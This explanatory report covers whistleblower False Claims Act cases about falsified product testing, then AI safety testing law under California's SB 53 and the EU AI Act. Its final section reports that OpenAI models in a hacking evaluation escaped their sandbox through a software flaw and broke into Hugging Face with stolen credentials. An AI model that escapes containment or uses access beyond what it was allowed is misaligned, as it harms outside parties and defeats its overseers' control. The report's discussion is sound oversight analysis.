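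Thakur received $48.6 million, about 14% of the $350 million civil settlement. This looks lower than the 15% minimum, probably because state governments received part of the settlement and the federal minimum applies only to the federal part.

The guilty plea makes this case much better evidence of wrongdoing than the 3M settlement, because Ranbaxy admitted lying to the FDA. But the plea covered only drugs from two factories, Paonta Sahib and Dewas, so it doesn't establish everything Thakur reported about the company's data.

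The plea also meant there was no trial. The judge unsealed Thakur's complaint on the day Ranbaxy pleaded guilty (Eban, 2013, *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’*). Patients and doctors therefore first learned about the falsified data from the FDA in 2009, four years before they read the whistleblower's account. A regulator that can block a product can act without waiting for a qui tam suit to finish.

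### Zylon in bulletproof vests

Zylon is a strong synthetic fibre that armour makers used as an alternative to Kevlar. It lost strength in normal heat and humidity, a serious problem in a bulletproof vest because an officer may wear it for hours against warm, damp skin. A vest that passed a test when new could fail to stop the same type of bullet after a few summers.

Toyobo, a Japanese company, was the only maker of Zylon fibre. The Justice Department alleged in *Japanese Fiber Manufacturer to Pay $66 Million for Alleged False Claims* that Toyobo knew from at least 2001 to 2005 that the fibre rapidly lost strength. National Law Review reported that Toyobo also allegedly published misleading data that understated the problem and ran a public campaign to persuade armour makers to keep selling Zylon vests.

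A fibre maker could mislead armour makers with accurate data if it stored its samples in cool, dry air, published how little they weakened, and left out the results from warm, humid air. Publishing such data can do more harm than publishing nothing, because buyers with no data might run their own tests.

Aaron Westrick had worked for Second Chance Body Armor, a Michigan company that made vests from Toyobo's fibre. He brought a qui tam suit over the vests, and the government intervened in 2005, according to the law firm Beasley Allen. Second Chance supplied many of the vests that the General Services Administration (GSA), a federal purchasing agency, bought for law enforcement. The Justice Department also reimbursed local police forces for many of the vests their officers wore.

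Toyobo sold fibre and never had to send the government an invoice for a vest, so the government accused it of causing other companies' false claims. It also pursued others in the supply chain:

- Itochu, which imported the fibre for Toyobo and allegedly knew that it degraded quickly, paid $6.75 million, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Maker of Defective Bulletproof Vests Repays $6.75 Million for False Claims*.
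- Teijin, another importer, paid $1.5 million, as the Justice Department's *Importer of Defective Zylon Fiber Used in Bullet Proof Vests Reaches Settlement* announced.
- Richard Davis, who founded Second Chance and ran it, gave up $1.2 million in frozen assets and paid another $125,000. The government based this amount on what he could afford.

The case against Toyobo was much harder. In August 2016, the parties were still arguing about whether the court should revive some of the claims, according to Law360's *UNITED STATES OF AMERICA, et al v. SECOND CHANCE BODY ARMOR INC*. The government said the court should revive them because of the Supreme Court's *Escobar* decision earlier that year.

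Toyobo settled for $66 million in March 2018. *Highly Contested Defective Bullet Proof Vest Case Ends in Victory for Whistleblower* (2018), by Westrick's lawyers at Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, reports that the litigation lasted 13 years and that his reward was $5.77 million. That is only about 9% of the settlement, so part of the money probably didn't count as proceeds of his suit.

The government had already recovered more than $66 million from 16 others involved in making or selling Zylon vests, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon, so the total came to more than $132 million. The Justice Department later said it would use $11 million from a settlement to help local police buy new vests. That would help users more directly than anything in the government's settlement with 3M.

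Some data on Zylon was public all along, but it was allegedly the wrong data. The long litigation made public the government's account of what Toyobo knew. Because Toyobo settled, no jury decided whether that account was right.

### Insect Shield's army uniforms

In the most recent case, the government described in unusual detail how a company could turn failing results into passing ones. Several clothing makers with army contracts hired Insect Shield, a North Carolina company, to treat combat uniforms with permethrin and test them. Permethrin is an insecticide that protects soldiers from ticks and mosquitoes, and the contracts set limits on its level in the uniforms.

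The army could accept uniforms only after the permethrin test was complete (Army Times, 2026), so Insect Shield had a strong reason to test quickly. An outside laboratory sent the company a spreadsheet of results for each lot. According to Task & Purpose's *Army Combat Uniform's insect repellent at center of fraud case*, the government alleged that Insect Shield shared those results only if the lot had passed. The company also allegedly tested leftover fabric when it should have tested garments picked at random from the finished uniforms.

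The Justice Department's *Insect Shield LLC and Co-Founder’s Estate Agree to Pay $1.4M* lists four practices that the government alleged between 2015 and 2021:

1. combining results from different rounds of testing;
2. relabelling samples to hide where they came from;
3. retesting uniforms more often than the contract allowed;
4. concealing failed results.

Combining rounds of testing can make a test almost useless. Suppose a contract requires all ten samples from a lot to pass, and each sample has a 60% chance of passing. The chance that all ten pass in one round is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If the company instead runs two rounds and reports any ten passing samples out of the 20, it has about an 87% chance of finding enough to pass the lot, using only real readings.

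Relabelling makes this harder to catch. An inspector who sees ten results with sample numbers from two rounds might ask about the other results. If all ten have numbers from one round, the report looks like an ordinary pass.

#### What the company's own messages said

Besides spreadsheets, the government had a 2016 email exchange and an internal diagram of the company's workflow. In the emails, Insect Shield's director of military programmes called the test results "erratic". The chief financial officer replied that the company tested more as a safeguard, but that "when they all fail doesn't do us any good", and that the company couldn't trace why the failures were happening. The workflow diagram included a place for failing results.

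These messages could mean that the company ran extra tests out of caution because its process was unreliable and nobody understood why, but that doesn't explain why it would send the army only the passing results. An executive who doesn't know why uniforms keep failing has an especially good reason to tell the customer, because he can't tell which other lots are safe. The government also alleged that Richard Lane, the company's co-founder, and other employees found the contract's requirements "too rigorous".

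Insect Shield disputed the allegations throughout. Its lawyer told Bloomberg Government that they came from a former employee and concerned transactions from many years ago (*Insect Shield Settles Fraud Suit Involving Army Uniforms*, 2026).

#### Six years from complaint to settlement

Emelia Downs, a former programme manager at Insect Shield, filed her qui tam suit on 1 October 2019. The government intervened on 15 September 2023, almost four years later, and filed its own complaint that December. The court sent the case to mediation in July 2024, and the parties ended it in January 2026.

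The Justice Department's *Pro Tanto Settlement Agreement* covers false test results from January 2015 to the end of December 2021. If the government's dates are right, Insect Shield kept falsifying results for more than two years after Downs reported it. The seal may have helped investigators during that time, but soldiers were still receiving uniforms that the government had reason to doubt. The army may have found it hard to stop using Insect Shield because only one other contractor treated uniforms this way.

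The settlement was small compared with the federal contracts, which were worth more than $63 million. Insect Shield agreed to pay $875,000 and Lane's estate $525,000, for a total of $1.4 million, half of which was restitution. Downs's share was 22.5% of the total, or $315,000. The alleged conduct affected more than 430 lots of uniforms.

The government could have asked for much more at a trial. Its complaint cited a minimum penalty of $13,508 for each false claim. If each of 430 lots had led to one false claim, the penalties would have been at least $5.8 million, before any damages. But the government would have had to prove its case, and the company might not have been able to pay. The company is paying most of its share over two years. If it goes bankrupt before it finishes paying, the government can claim about $2.8 million, minus what it has already received. This suggests the government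 thought its claim was worth more than the amount it accepted.

In December 2023, the government's complaint gave the public a good description of the alleged scheme by quoting the company's emails. The parties settled without a trial or a finding of liability. The settlement agreement doesn't contain the laboratory's spreadsheets, so a soldier who wore one of these uniforms in 2018 can't use it to find out whether his lot failed.

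### What the successful cases have in common

| Case | What the company allegedly did with its tests | Who brought it out | Money | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3M earplugs | Stopped a poor test and reran it with a different fitting method | Moldex, a competitor | $9.1 million to the government in 2018; about $6 billion to users from 2023 | Allegations in 2018; testimony and records from 2020 and at later trials |
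| Ranbaxy drugs | Fabricated data, kept incomplete records and didn't report failed stability tests | Dinesh Thakur, a director | $500 million in 2013, including $150 million in criminal penalties | FDA accusations in 2009; the complaint and guilty plea in 2013 |
| Zylon vests | Understated how fast the fibre weakened | Aaron Westrick, who had worked for a vest maker | More than $132 million in total, including $66 million from Toyobo in 2018 | Misleading data from Toyobo; the government's allegations during the litigation |
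| Insect Shield uniforms | Combined rounds, relabelled samples, retested too often and hid failures | Emelia Downs, a former programme manager | $1.4 million in 2026 | Allegations and quoted emails in 2023; no full test records in the settlement |

All four relators had inside knowledge of the product or the company's records. Thakur, Westrick and Downs got it through their jobs, and Moldex probably got it through earlier litigation.

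A required test or specification also made the falsehood much easier to identify. Insect Shield's contracts limited the permethrin level and the number of retests, so investigators could compare what the company did with what it had agreed to do. Federal rules specified how Aearo had to measure its rating, and Ranbaxy's drugs had to meet the terms of their FDA approval. Zylon fits this part of the pattern least well, since the main allegation concerned how the fibre aged and what Toyobo told customers about it. That may be one reason the case took 13 years, though four cases are too few to be sure.

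The third element in these cases was federal money. The federal government bought earplugs, uniforms and some vests directly, and it reimbursed spending on drugs and local police vests. Without that money, these cases would have needed a different law, such as the consumer-protection law that New York used against GlaxoSmithKline over its trials of the antidepressant Paxil.

These factors were enough to recover money, but they didn't guarantee that anyone would publish the test results. The earplug records came out because a very large number of people had injuries they could plausibly blame on the product. A soldier who catches Lyme disease would find it much harder to prove that too little permethrin in his uniform caused it, so lawyers have less reason to bring thousands of such cases. Public disclosure may therefore depend less on the size of the fraud than on whether its victims can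 prove it harmed them.

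## Why did other cases fail despite contrary test results?

Relators have also sued over contrary test results and recovered nothing. Joshua Harman sued over highway guardrails, and two former Merck employees sued over the mumps vaccine. They lost because federal agencies had kept paying for the products after learning of the allegations. Nira Schwartz sued over missile-defence software and lost because the government argued that her case could expose military secrets. The courts that ruled against these relators didn't decide whether the companies' statements were false.

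### What the government does when it knows

The modern test of materiality comes from a case about a Massachusetts clinic's Medicaid bills. Yarushka Rivera received counselling at the clinic and died of a seizure in 2009, aged 17. Her mother and stepfather then learned that only one of the five professionals who had treated her was properly licensed. The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for services such as individual therapy. The sessions had taken place, so the bills were accurate in a narrow sense.

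In *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), a unanimous Supreme Court held that bills for services by staff who didn't meet basic licensing rules could be half-truths, because anyone reading them would assume the staff met those rules. Under this theory, called implied certification, a request for payment is misleading if it omits a breach of an important requirement. The theory applies at least when the request makes a specific statement about the goods or services and the omission makes that statement misleading. The Court left open whether it also covers requests that make no such statement.

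The omission must also be material. The Justice Department argued that any breach is material if it would entitle the government to refuse payment. Thomas rejected this because it would make even trivial breaches material. Under the department's theory, a health contractor that agreed to buy American-made staplers would commit fraud by billing for its services without mentioning that it used foreign ones.

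Courts instead weigh several kinds of evidence of materiality. It helps the relator if the government labelled the requirement a condition of payment, but the label alone isn't decisive. A minor breach isn't material, but a serious one can be, even if the contract never mentions the requirement. For example, a company that sells guns to the government knows that they have to shoot, whether or not the contract says so. If the company knows that the government usually refuses to pay over this kind of breach, the breach is probably material. But Justice Thomas wrote that if the government pays a claim in full despite actual knowledge of the breach, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement isn't material.

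If the Department of Veterans Affairs reads the filter technician's test log and stops buying the filters, she has good evidence that the failed leak tests mattered. If the department reads the log but keeps paying full price for three years, the company will argue that the department never cared about the tests.

### Trinity's guardrails

The blunt end of a guardrail can spear a car that hits it head-on. The ET-Plus, a steel head fitted to the end of the rail, reduced this risk. In a crash, it flattened the rail and pushed it aside while the posts broke one after another and slowed the car. Engineers at the Texas A&M Transportation Institute designed the ET-Plus, and Trinity Industries made it. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) reimbursed states for rail ends that met its crash-test standards and accepted the ET-Plus in 2000.

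In 2005, Trinity narrowed the channel that guides the rail into the head from five inches to four. Judge Higginbotham's 2017 opinion in *Joshua Harman v. Trinity Industries, Inc., et al* quotes a 2004 email in which a Trinity executive estimated that this would save $2 a unit, or $50,000 a year, and wrote, "I'm feeling that we could make this change with no announcement." The company's emails also discussed improving the product and asking the institute to agree first. The institute crash-tested the ET-Plus in May 2005, and Trinity sent the FHWA the report, which didn't mention the narrower channel. Trinity and the institute later said they had left out a drawing by mistake.

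Harman had been a customer and a competitor of Trinity. He drove across the country looking for crashes into guardrails, collected several guardrail heads, and concluded that the design changes were causing accidents. In January 2012, he presented his findings to FHWA officials, who photographed and measured the heads. The agency then met with Trinity and continued to tell states that the ET-Plus qualified for reimbursement. Harman filed his qui tam suit that March, and the government declined to intervene.

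In June 2014, a month before trial, the FHWA stated in a memorandum that the 2005 crash test had used the four-inch channel and that the ET-Plus had been eligible for federal money ever since. The first trial ended in a mistrial, but the jury at the second trial that October found for Harman.

Harman's damages expert estimated that the government had spent about $218 million on the modified units and subtracted $43 million for their scrap value. The jury put the loss at $175 million. Tripling that amount and adding $138 million in penalties for 16,771 false claims brought the total to $663 million. The scrap value was a weak basis for such a large sum, because Harman's lawyers had told the expert to assume that the units were worthless as safety equipment, and the government had lost nothing if they worked as well as the old ones.

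#### The five failed crash tests

The FHWA's memorandum was a serious problem for Harman, so his lawyers looked for facts the agency hadn't known when writing it. They found five failed crash tests that Trinity had never reported, and told the jurors that they were the first people in America to see the tests.

The tests involved an experimental guardrail that angled away from the road, while the approved ET-Plus ran parallel to it. Trinity never sold the angled version or asked the FHWA to approve it, and the institute abandoned the project after the failures. According to an institute engineer, the FHWA knew about the experiments and didn't want the results.

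The Fifth Circuit held that the five tests were irrelevant, and they didn't show that the approved system had failed. But both versions used the same kind of head, so a cautious regulator might still have wanted to know how it behaved at an angle. A relator who relies on an unreported test failure needs to show that the company tested the product it was selling, in a set-up that matches its claim.

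#### Why Harman lost the $663 million

The Fifth Circuit reversed the judgment in September 2017. Judge Higginbotham wrote that continued payment doesn't automatically defeat a relator's claim but makes materiality much harder to prove. Here, the FHWA had gone further and explicitly reaffirmed its approval.

Harman argued that Trinity had obtained that approval by hiding the changes. The court replied that the FHWA's knowledge mattered, regardless of its source. Harman had told the agency about the changes himself, with slides and sample heads, so his case would have failed even if Trinity had deliberately hidden them.

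The court also doubted whether Trinity had made a false statement or known that it was false, but it didn't decide either question. Trinity had argued that it couldn't have acted knowingly if its reading of an unclear disclosure rule was reasonable. That argument would be weaker today, because the Supreme Court later held in *SuperValu* that knowledge depends on what the company actually believed.

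#### What the public learned about the guardrails

The suit failed, but it made a lot of evidence public. Jurors heard the emails and the engineers' explanations in open court. Harman's Supreme Court filing, *Harman Appendix* (2018), reproduces certificates stating that the ET-Plus met the federal crash standard, along with testimony by the president of Trinity's highway business.

The verdict also led the FHWA to order independent crash tests, and Trinity suspended sales while it waited for them. The ET-Plus passed, and a task force that examined more than 1,000 installed units concluded that the tested ones were representative. These tests gave drivers better information than the 3M settlement gave soldiers, although a separate review of real crashes was unfinished when the Fifth Circuit ruled.

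### Merck's mumps vaccine

Merck made the only mumps vaccine in the United States from 1967 until 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Declines to Revive Mumps Vaccine Antitrust Case Against Merck* (2025). Stephen Krahling and Joan Wlochowski, who had worked in a Merck laboratory that tested the vaccine, alleged that Merck had misled the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which buys vaccines for children whose families may not be able to afford them. Judge Shwartz sets out the test results in detail in *United States ex rel. Krahling v. Merck & Co* (2024).

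#### How much virus each dose contained

The vaccine contains live virus, which loses strength in storage. The label listed about 20,000 infectious units of mumps virus per dose (10^4.3, which the court gives as 4.3 on a logarithmic scale) and a shelf life of 24 months. Merck had applied this figure to new doses, but in the 1990s the FDA told the company that doses had to meet it until their expiry date. In February 2000, Merck started adding more virus to each dose.

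In 2001, the FDA warned Merck that some older batches had fallen below the required strength and might still be on the market. Merck calculated that 225 batches, or about 23 million doses, might fall below the strength on the label before they expired. It expected 107 of these to fall below 10,000 units. Merck mentioned the 107 batches in drafts of its reply to the FDA but left them out of the final version. Merck told the agency only that a dose starting at about 20,000 units would average about 4,000 after two years. An FDA scientist could have inferred from this that older doses were weak, but not how many there were. The FDA closed the matter without a recall.

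Some internal documents also suggested that even the stronger doses might not last 24 months. Merck replied that the documents relied on preliminary data, and that no batch made after the increase had tested below the figure on the label before it expired.

#### Whether the vaccine worked against wild virus

Merck also wanted permission to lower the amount of virus promised on the label, so it ran a trial called Protocol 007. Researchers tested people's blood before and after vaccination and counted how many without mumps antibodies developed them. Merck had to show a rate of at least 90%, among other conditions. The FDA required Merck to test the blood against a wild strain because people catch wild mumps, not the weakened virus in the vaccine.

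The rate was 91% to 96% against the vaccine's own strain, but ranged from 76% down to 56% or lower against wild strains. Merck then proposed a different version of the vaccine strain, which the FDA agreed to treat as wild. Merck also added rabbit antibodies to the blood samples.

In 2001, one of the relators told the FDA that the laboratory was destroying data and wrongly lowering the number of people recorded as having antibodies before vaccination. People who already have antibodies can't count as successes, so recording fewer of them could raise the success rate. FDA inspectors found that staff had changed raw data without giving a reason and that notebooks didn't identify who had done each task.

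Merck said it had retrained its staff, and that a new analysis showed the corrections made no difference to the success rate. The FDA rejected that analysis because Merck hadn't set out a plan for it in advance, and in 2004 it found the data inadequate to support the new label. The FDA approved the label in 2007 using a different antibody test, which it had come to accept as the science developed. Merck has denied wrongdoing and never reduced the amount of virus it put into new doses.

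#### The rulings for Merck

The relators sued in 2010, and the government declined to intervene two years later. After discovery, a district judge ruled for Merck in 2023 without a trial, and the Third Circuit upheld that decision in August 2024. Both courts assumed that Merck had made false statements but held that the statements weren't material to the CDC.

The CDC based its purchases on its own studies of the vaccine's real-world effectiveness. The median estimate for two doses was 88%, with a range of 31% to 95%. The agency knew this was lower than in Merck's original trials. From 2001, when the FDA heard the relator's concerns, to 2019, the CDC made about 18 annual contracts with Merck and paid each one in full. The contracts required a shelf life of only 12 months on delivery.

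The Justice Department told the district court that the government lacked actual knowledge of any violation because it hadn't yet "distilled and synthesized everything". The government had received some of the material three and a half years earlier. Shwartz held that the government can know the facts before it decides what it thinks of them.

In 2019, the relators persuaded the court to let them send parts of their expert evidence to the heads of the CDC, the FDA and the health department, so that officials could decide whether there was a public-health problem. The officials required no corrective action, and the Third Circuit treated the delivery as further proof that the government knew. The relators had also given up any argument that Merck had defrauded the FDA, so they couldn't claim that fraud had tainted the vaccine's licence.

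Doctors brought a separate antitrust case, alleging that Merck had deceived the government to protect its monopoly and had overcharged them. Bloomberg Law's *Merck Escapes Antitrust Liability in Suit Over Its Mumps Vaccine* (2024) reports that the Third Circuit found some evidence for their claim but ruled for Merck because antitrust law protects genuine petitions to the government. In October 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the doctors' appeal.

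Neither ruling established that Merck's data were sound. The Third Circuit's opinion in the whistleblower case, which anyone can read, describes the 225 batches and the poor results against wild strains. That is far more than the public learns from most settlements.

### Does the test reward passive agencies?

Relators' lawyers object that an agency may keep paying for reasons unrelated to whether the company's statements matter, such as having no other supplier or being reluctant to admit a mistake. Law360's *Stephen Krahling, et al v. Merck & Co Inc* reports that the Merck relators told the Third Circuit that the CDC's purchases didn't prove it "knew but didn't care" about the alleged deception. A whistleblower group's brief supporting them, The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *U.S. ex rel. Krahling & Wlochowski v. Merck & Co. Inc* (2023), argues that no single factor should decide materiality.

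This criticism is especially strong for vaccines. Merck made the only mumps vaccine in the country, and a weaker vaccine is much better than none, so the CDC could hardly stop buying it because Merck had overstated its strength. The Third Circuit replied that the CDC kept buying from Merck after GlaxoSmithKline's vaccine arrived in 2022, and that the CDC's advisers called the two vaccines fully interchangeable. This is decent evidence that the CDC was satisfied with Merck's vaccine in 2022, but weaker evidence of how the agency would have reacted to the full test results in 2001.

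The best defence of the test is that juries shouldn't overrule expert regulators. Higginbotham wrote that the FHWA had to weigh costs and safety on roads across the country, and that seven jurors in Marshall, Texas, couldn't make that choice for it. He added that an agency has strong reasons to reject a product if a mistake could kill people. Business groups emphasise predictability. According to a brief described in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates*, the verdict against Trinity left companies unable to rely even on the government's express statements about compliance.

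This defence is strong when an agency has investigated and explained its decision, as the FHWA did, and much weaker when the only evidence is that the government kept paying. For example, Higginbotham discusses a suit in which the Ninth Circuit let relators continue even though the government had kept paying for Gilead's HIV drugs. The relators alleged that Gilead had used an unapproved supplier in China. The court reasoned that fraud might have tainted the FDA's approval, and that Gilead had already stopped using the supplier by the time of the later payments.

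When the government learned of a violation can also save a case. When *Escobar* returned to the First Circuit, the family's suit survived partly because there was no evidence that the state knew about the clinic's violations when it paid the bills. The filter technician would have a similar argument about any batch that Veterans Affairs bought before it saw her log.

The rule still puts relators in a difficult position. An employee who finds a dangerous defect ought to tell the agency quickly, and doing so before the defect becomes public can protect her right to sue. But if officials do nothing, the company can use her warning and their inaction as evidence that the defect didn't matter to the agency.

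#### Rulings since 2025

Recent appellate decisions don't seem to have changed the test. In April 2025, the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit that accused Bayer, Johnson & Johnson and others of hiding antibiotics' side effects from the FDA, according to Mealey's *3rd Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of FCA Suit Over ‘Hiding’ Antibiotics’ Side Effects* (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had urged this result in its *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2024), arguing that the side effects couldn't be material because the FDA had reviewed the allegations and kept its approval in place.

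None of the four leading rulings from the first half of 2026 that Gibson Dunn discusses is about materiality. Change may come from state legislatures instead. A bill introduced in Minnesota in April 2026 would write into the state's false claims law that payment despite knowledge of fraud doesn't settle materiality, but it wouldn't change the federal Act.

### TRW's missile-defence software

A missile-defence interceptor has to find a warhead in space among decoys and debris. In the 1990s, TRW developed software for this task as a subcontractor to Boeing. Nira Schwartz, a senior engineer who worked at TRW for six months, sued after the company fired her. She alleged that TRW had falsified test results to hide that its software couldn't tell warheads from other objects (Los Angeles Times' *TRW Missile Suit Dismissed* (2003)).

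Her allegations led to several official inquiries into a June 1997 flight test. Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published two reports on the test in 2002. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) records that Boeing and TRW claimed the test had achieved its main objectives but acknowledged some sensor abnormalities.

According to Fox News' *GAO*, a news article on the findings, the equipment that cooled and calibrated the sensor didn't work properly, and the sensor frequently registered objects that didn't exist. Boeing and TRW had nevertheless called the sensor's performance excellent. They had analysed only about 12 of the more than 60 seconds of data, partly because of the malfunctions.

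Leaving out four-fifths of the data could be reasonable if the claim is only that the software can recognise a warhead when the sensor works, because testing that requires clean data. But a score from 12 seconds of good data doesn't show that the whole system would find a warhead, because a real interceptor couldn't discard the other 48 seconds.

The Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* reported that GAO found no fraud. GAO also didn't decide whether the test had failed. An FBI investigation concluded that TRW hadn't tried to defraud the government. TRW said Schwartz had lacked the security clearance to see critical data. The Pentagon dismissed the findings as irrelevant because it had since chosen another design, which was a fair point about the programme's future but didn't address whether the contractors had described the 1997 test accurately.

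#### The state-secrets privilege

No jury considered that question. The state-secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of court if its release would endanger national security. A case can sometimes continue without the secret evidence, but a judge may dismiss it if a trial would put the secrets at risk. The government can invoke the privilege even in a suit between private parties.

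Congressman Howard Berman and Senator Charles Grassley wrote the 1980s amendments that strengthened the False Claims Act. In February 2003, they warned Attorney General John Ashcroft not to misuse the state secrets privilege against Schwartz, according to *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets* (2003), from Berman's office. Later that month, a judge dismissed her seven-year-old suit after government lawyers argued that it could jeopardise national security. She also lost a separate suit against Raytheon. In *Schwartz v. Raytheon Co* (2005), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal because the government had determined that the case threatened its interest in protecting military secrets.

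The government has a legitimate reason to hide how its interceptors recognise decoys, since an enemy could use the information to build better ones. But the privilege can also protect a contractor that has misreported its tests, and the government may also want to avoid embarrassment over a weapon it paid for.

The public learned about the 12 seconds through Congress rather than the court. The *Ghosroy Final Letter* (2005) to Berman recounts that he and Grassley had asked GAO for one of its two reviews, and GAO published its findings a year before the judge dismissed the suit. A policy the Attorney General adopted in 2009 might have given Schwartz another route. The Federation of American Scientists' *Court Dismisses Case Based on State Secrets Privilege* describes his pledge to refer credible claims of wrongdoing to an agency's inspector general if a court dismisses them on state-secrets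 grounds. An inspector general with the right clearance could check the excluded data, although the public might never see the result.

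## How much AI safety testing is still voluntary?

In most of the earlier cases, a regulator or a customer specified the test. An AI developer usually picks its own tests and decides what counts as a bad score, so a result that contradicts its public claims may not break any testing rule. California and the European Union now regulate parts of this process, and New York will follow in January 2027.

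A law can require a developer to run a test, publish the result, give it to an authority, or avoid misstating it. Each duty is weak without the others. A developer that has to publish its results but can choose its tests may pick easy ones. If it only has to give the results to officials, its customers may never see them.

| Duty | California (SB 53) | European Union (AI Act) | US federal government |
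|---|---|---|---|
| Run a test | Only what the developer's own framework promises | Yes, for the most capable models | No general duty |
| Publish the result | A summary, when the developer releases a model | Limited; the Code of Practice calls for some summaries | No general duty |
| Give it to an authority | Confidential summaries of risk from internal use, and reports of some incidents | Documents on request, and reports of serious incidents | Voluntary agreements |
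| Not misstate it | Ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Fines for misleading answers to the Commission | A crime to lie knowingly to an agency |

### What California requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

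SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, and uses outside evaluators. But the law doesn't name any tests or set a maximum score. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, called the bill "very light-touch".

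The duty to test is therefore indirect. A developer that commits in its framework to a biological-weapons test before every release breaks the law by skipping the test, but a framework with fewer commitments creates fewer legal obligations. The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public might not learn about a weaker threshold until a month after the developer adopted it, when the model could already be on sale.

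When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report, and a system card can serve as one. The report must summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments that the developer carried out under its framework, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators. This duty removes much of the advantage that a large developer could once gain by publishing nothing, but it covers only assessments made under the framework, and only in summary. A developer could argue that the duty doesn't cover an engineer's informal experiment, even if the model scored badly.

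SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The law probably wouldn't apply if a developer hid a test showing that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to individual users.

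#### What only the state sees

A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. It sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The state's public-records law doesn't cover these summaries. Legislators had planned to make the assessments public but dropped the idea in response to opposition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

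There are decent security reasons for this secrecy, since an assessment could describe how a model got around its controls. But a company's unreleased models may be its most capable, and the public can't check the company's claims about them against even a summary of the results.

Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The full version would help an investigator who later wants to see a redacted score, but it wouldn't include scores that the developer left out of every draft.

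#### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 bans "materially false or misleading" statements by a frontier developer about the catastrophic risks its models pose and how it manages them. A large developer also must not mislead anyone about whether it follows its own framework. The ban should cover blog posts and interviews as well as system cards, because it isn't limited to documents the law requires. It can also apply to half-truths, because it covers misleading statements as well as false ones.

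The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith by the developer and reasonable in the circumstances. This exception therefore does not cover an absurd claim about a model's safety that an executive sincerely believes, or a plausible one that the executive privately knows is wrong.

The statute doesn't define "materially". In False Claims Act cases, judges can ask whether a false statement would have influenced the government's decision to pay. A public safety claim isn't tied to one obvious decision like that, so a court might ask whether the claim could have affected how customers used the model, how officials responded to the model, or whether the developer released it.

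The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. For a company that only just qualifies as large, that is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a customer, competitor or employee can't sue for it as a relator can under the False Claims Act. Smaller frontier developers must also obey the ban, but SB 53 sets no penalty for them if they break it.

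### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating these rules. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and classified it as "high" risk for cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group alleged that OpenAI released the model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

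OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the system card. It had concluded from tests and the judgment of internal experts that the model lacked this autonomy. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

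OpenAI's reading may be right, but a developer that writes its own rules shouldn't benefit much from writing them unclearly. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The legal effect of any ambiguity depends on which part of SB 53 the attorney general uses. The good-faith exception applies to misleading statements but not to a failure to follow the framework, so an honest misreading could in principle still lead to a penalty.

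The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The public therefore had OpenAI's framework, its system card and two opposing readings of them, but no ruling on which reading was correct.

### When does a dangerous incident have to be reported?

SB 53 separately requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how it happened.

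OpenAI turned off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks so it could measure how well they could hack. It put the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose only route out was a service that fetched software libraries. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved between machines until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials. OpenAI said the models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

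KQED said that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack, because the law covers only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm and excludes this kind of safety evaluation. That is mostly right about harm, but even if nobody is hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

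The exclusion for evaluations is also narrower than KQED suggests. It covers a test designed to elicit that deceptive behaviour, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. The better argument for OpenAI is that exploiting a software flaw isn't the same as deceiving the developer.

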